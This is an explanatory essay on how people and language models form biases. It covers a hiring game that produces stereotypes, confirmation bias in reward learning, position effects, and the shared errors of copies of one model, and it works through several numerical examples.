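The 22-point gap in the last row is mostly due to luck. With ten meetings per group and a 90% success rate, the best and worst records will differ by about 18 points on average. Uneven sampling causes the larger gaps in the other rows.

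People who only watched gave slightly more spread-out estimates than people who chose, so the effect doesn't require a feeling of control or pride in one's own choices. Shuffling the results removed only 28% of the extra spread (measured by the standard deviation of each person's four estimates). Most of the effect therefore seems to come from how often people met each group rather than from which choices happened to turn out well.

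It is less clear that people weighed their evidence wrongly. In the shuffled condition, bad results were no longer concentrated in the neglected groups. A learner that started with no idea of the success rates should then have given the group it met least an average estimate of 70% or more, but people gave their lowest group 59%. They may have been too pessimistic about groups they hardly knew, or they may have started with lower expectations than the simulated learner. The published averages also come from ranking the groups separately for each person, which can exaggerate the gaps. To settle this, researchers would have to ask participants for their expectations beforehand and compare each person's estimates with the results that person saw.

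### The later version with twenty jobs

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) added the twenty jobs that language models later had to fill. Its 1,310 participants either made the hiring decisions or watched the mayor make them at random. Those who decided sorted the groups by type of job and rated the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence than the watchers did. Some people came to think of one group as competent but untrustworthy and another as trustworthy but incompetent. They also generalised between jobs, so someone who had found that Rekus made good custodians might hire them as cashiers and dishwashers too.

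In a further experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried to make participants explore more by paying a bonus for variety, lowering the success rate, or making two of the groups unavailable most of the time. All three changes spread the hires more evenly. When groups were unavailable, this was partly automatic, since people often couldn't pick their favourite. The participants' ratings of the groups are therefore better evidence of a change in belief. These ratings moved closer together in all three cases, and lowering the success rate had about twice the effect of either other change.

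A bonus for variety also reduced sorting in the models that Wu and colleagues tested, but they didn't measure whether the models' ratings of the villages changed, as people's did.

### Why models might sort for other reasons

People and models both sorted equal groups, but people also reported beliefs that matched their choices. The evidence that models hold such beliefs is weak, because they could produce the same sorting by habitually returning to the last successful village or by using a fixed association.

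Another possibility is that some models were trained on text about the experiment. The first human study appeared in 2022 and the later one went online in 2024, and both used the group names Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The later paper includes an example of a participant who gave Aimas the high-status, high-trust jobs and Rekus the low-status, low-trust ones. A model trained on that text could have learned to associate these names with groups that specialise. Nobody has shown that this happened, but repeating the game with new names would be an easy way to check.

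The replay conditions would also work with models. Researchers could give one model's hiring record to a fresh copy that had made none of the choices, then ask the copy to estimate each village's success rates. If it gave accurate estimates but still favoured the same villages when hiring, its choices would reflect a habit. If its estimates were further from the truth than the record justified, it would have a false belief about the villages.

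### Learning more from outcomes that confirm a choice

Psychologists have found a confirmation bias in simple reward learning, where people choose repeatedly between two symbols and try to work out which pays more often. Palminteri and colleagues ran two experiments for *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, with 20 people in each, and found that people learned more from results that supported their choice. When people saw only the result of their own choice, they learned more from results that were better than expected than from worse ones. When they also saw what the other symbol would have paid, they learned more from its bad results than from its good ones.

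The bias seems to depend on the learner making the choice. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenter chose for them. Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, whose bias disappeared when the task no longer implied that they were choosing.

This resemblance is closer than the one in the hiring game, because the bias appears and disappears under similar conditions. But in language models, the pattern could still come from human text or from training for reward. Human text isn't the only possible source of such a pattern, since Palminteri and Lebreton's 2022 review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reports similar asymmetries across species, and animals can't have picked them up from writing.

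### Whether people really have this bias

The asymmetry may partly be an artefact of how researchers analyse the choices. They usually see only which symbol a person picks, and infer the learning rates by finding the values that best fit those choices. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, loses and picks it again. The person may have learned little from the loss, or may have learned fully from it but tend to repeat choices out of habit.

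In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated learners that learned equally from good and bad results but tended to repeat their choices. The standard analysis wrongly found asymmetric learning in them. Palminteri and colleagues had considered repetition as an explanation, but only as a habit that depended on the most recent choice. Sugawara and Katahira modelled a habit that built up over several choices, then analysed new data from 143 people for each kind of feedback. The asymmetry disappeared in both groups. When they reanalysed two earlier data sets, it remained in one but not the other.

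Sugawara and Katahira checked their method on simulated learners with a few chosen settings, so it may be less able to separate the two explanations across the range of habits and learning rates found in real people. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran call the problem a "pervasive confound". These results leave the human bias plausible but its size uncertain.

Language models can also repeat choices out of habit. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models playing similar games fixated on the first option that gave a reward. Researchers who don't account for this habit could find confirmation bias in a model that had learned equally from every result. Asking the model to estimate both options' chances of reward after each round would help distinguish the two, because a habit of repeating choices needn't affect those estimates, whereas unequal learning should distort them.

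### Whether the asymmetry is a flaw

According to Inserm, the French medical research institute, the bias made people in Palminteri's experiments slower to adapt when the better option changed, and the most biased participants lost points.

Lefebvre and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the same experiments. They simulated each participant's task with that person's estimated level of random error, and tried every combination of learning rates. Most participants' rates were close to the combinations that earned the most. The two accounts are compatible because a moderate bias can make choices less vulnerable to random error, while a strong one makes a learner slow to change its choices. But the simulations used learning rates estimated without allowing for a habit of repeating choices that builds up over several of them. If Sugawara and Katahira are right about that habit,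 some of what looks like a well-adjusted bias may be repetition.

*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* offers a different defence, arguing that interpreting an unclear result in line with earlier beliefs can be a reasonable way to fill in missing information. If nine of a restaurant's last ten meals were good, an unclear comment about the eleventh probably describes a good meal. But it would be a mistake to count that interpretation as an eleventh independent observation. A program that labels dogs and then treats its labels as facts makes this mistake.

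Asymmetric learning can also preserve a belief that has no basis at all. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026) explains how this might happen when people receive misleading cues about how much something will hurt. Suppose the pain is equally likely to be 40 or 60 on a scale of 100, whatever the cue. After a cue suggesting high pain, a person learns three times as fast from pain that is worse than expected as from pain that is milder. Their expectation settles where the two pulls balance:

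3 × (60 − expectation) = expectation − 40

which gives 55. If the asymmetry reverses after a cue suggesting low pain, that expectation settles at 45. The cue contains no information, yet it keeps the person's expectations ten points apart however long the experiment continues.

Motivation may add to the asymmetry. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (2026) describes an account in which people favour feedback that reflects well on their choices. Its experiment used sources that sometimes lied, which would give people an excuse to believe favourable feedback and dismiss unfavourable feedback. The same design would be useful for testing a model. If the model dismissed only unfavourable feedback about its own choices, even when told how reliable the source was, it would be departing from the Bayesian standard, although that alone wouldn't establish a motive.

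### Rerunning, copying and erasing

Causes of bias are much easier to find in machines than in people, at least for biases that form in context, because researchers can change one entry in a model's record and keep everything else the same. Chen's invented histories came close to this. When Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how models copy preferences, every session began from the same model with no memory of the others. In human research, having someone watch a replay of another person's game is about as close as researchers get to rerunning a history, and the watcher is still a different person with a different past.

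Shared weights also make it easy to misread a large sample. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 sessions per condition for each model and treated each session as analogous to a human participant. But each model's sessions all used the same weights, and every GPT-4o answer they reviewed contained the same false inference about which currency people preferred. A hundred such sessions measure one model precisely but provide little evidence about other models, just as a hundred interviews with one person provide little evidence about the public.

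Copies of a model can also do more harm than a similar number of biased people. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and the error comes from its weights, the chance could be as high as 30%. Having several copies vote doesn't help if they share every error. Three independent reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time reach a wrong majority in 10.4% of cases, but three such copies are still wrong 20% of the time.

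Biases that start with luck, by contrast, can vary from person to person. In the human game, one person might favour Tufas and another Wekis, so their preferences would partly cancel across a city. The same should hold for copies of a model that form their preferences in separate conversations. But if a company gives all its copies one shared memory, one copy's bad luck can affect every copy's later decisions. This is an inference from experiments on how stored logs affected individual models. None of those experiments tested a memory shared across a company.

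A bias is also easier to erase in a machine if it exists only in the context. People in the later hiring study applied their preferences to imagined future hires, and no instruction could reliably make them forget what they had seen. An operator can clear a model's context completely, but this also deletes anything the model had correctly learned about the job.

### Biases copied from a description

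A model can acquire a bias from a description of it, as GPT-4o and Qwen did with papers on loss aversion. People can also be influenced by descriptions. In the first human hiring study, some participants read beforehand that one group was warmer and more competent than the others (for example, "Rekus are wealthy and very generous to their neighbors"). They later reported larger differences between equal groups than participants who hadn't read this.

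The participants had no reason to doubt what they read about the Rekus, so giving it some weight was reasonable, but the papers about loss aversion gave the models no reason to think that losses should count for more. A prompt that warns against a bias by describing it in detail might therefore strengthen the bias, so developers should compare the model's answers with and without the warning.

### Errors with no clear human counterpart

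Some machine errors seem to come from the way language models process text. Wu and colleagues cite work by R. Thomas McCoy and others for the finding that models lean towards simple or common patterns. This may be related to a result from Imran and colleagues, who found a larger shortfall in updating when the evidence sentences were less probable as text. An unusual sentence can be just as informative as a common one, so if the effect is real, models would be responding to how familiar the wording is as well as to the evidence.

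Wording affects people too, so calling these errors unique to machines would require comparisons with people. People also often give extra weight to what they hear first, just as models often make more use of the beginning of an input. But Chowdhury found that the start of the input already had more influence in an untrained network, where memory and attention as psychologists understand them can't be the cause. The base version of GPT-3 almost always picked the last option in a simple shopping question, which also looks unlike how an ordinary person shops.

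Position effects are easier to correct in machines. Someone who has compared two job applicants will remember the answer when asked again in the opposite order, but a model with a cleared context has no record of its first answer. Suppose a model gives Ana an 80% chance of being the better candidate when her application comes first and 50% when it comes second. If being first and being second shift the log odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, averaging the log odds removes the effect and gives 67%. This works only because the operator knows which feature to vary. To correct a bias that depends on rare words, the operator would have to paraphrase the text, and it might be hard to find paraphrases that make a sentence more or less familiar without changing its meaning.

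### Whether some human biases would improve machines

Fabi and Hagendorff argue for building human-like biases into AI more to improve accuracy than to save effort. One of their examples is forecasting infectious disease, where simple rules have done better than complex models. They add that a complex model fitted to a long history may adapt too slowly when conditions change. ENS, the French university where Palminteri works, makes a similar suggestion about confirmation bias in *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms*, based on simulations in which biased learners did better.

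The objection is that a shortcut suited to human limits may only make a machine less accurate. Fabi and Hagendorff accept part of this. They say a system with nearly unlimited computing power, a fixed set of categories and a stable environment presumably gains nothing from imitating human biases. They expect such biases to help where data are scarce or conditions keep changing.

The simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues test part of that expectation, and the results don't support building in confirmation bias. The simulations included tasks in which the better option changed once, changed three times or drifted gradually. When learners always picked the option with the higher estimate, none with biased learning rates earned significantly more than the best unbiased learner, even in the changing tasks. Biased learners had an advantage in those tasks only when choices were noisy.

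Some shortcuts, such as forecasting from only the latest figure, may do better than using the whole history when conditions change. Suppose a health agency has recorded about 100 cases of a disease every week for 50 weeks, and then the rate doubles to 200. The average of all 51 weeks is 102, so a forecast based on it would be far too low, while repeating the latest figure would be about right. But if the rate stays at 100 and the weekly counts vary with a standard deviation of 10, repeating the latest figure has an expected squared error of 200, compared with about 102 for the 50-week average. Someone who remembers only last week's count has to repeat it, but a computer can keep the whole history, run both methods and give more weight to whichever has been forecasting better.
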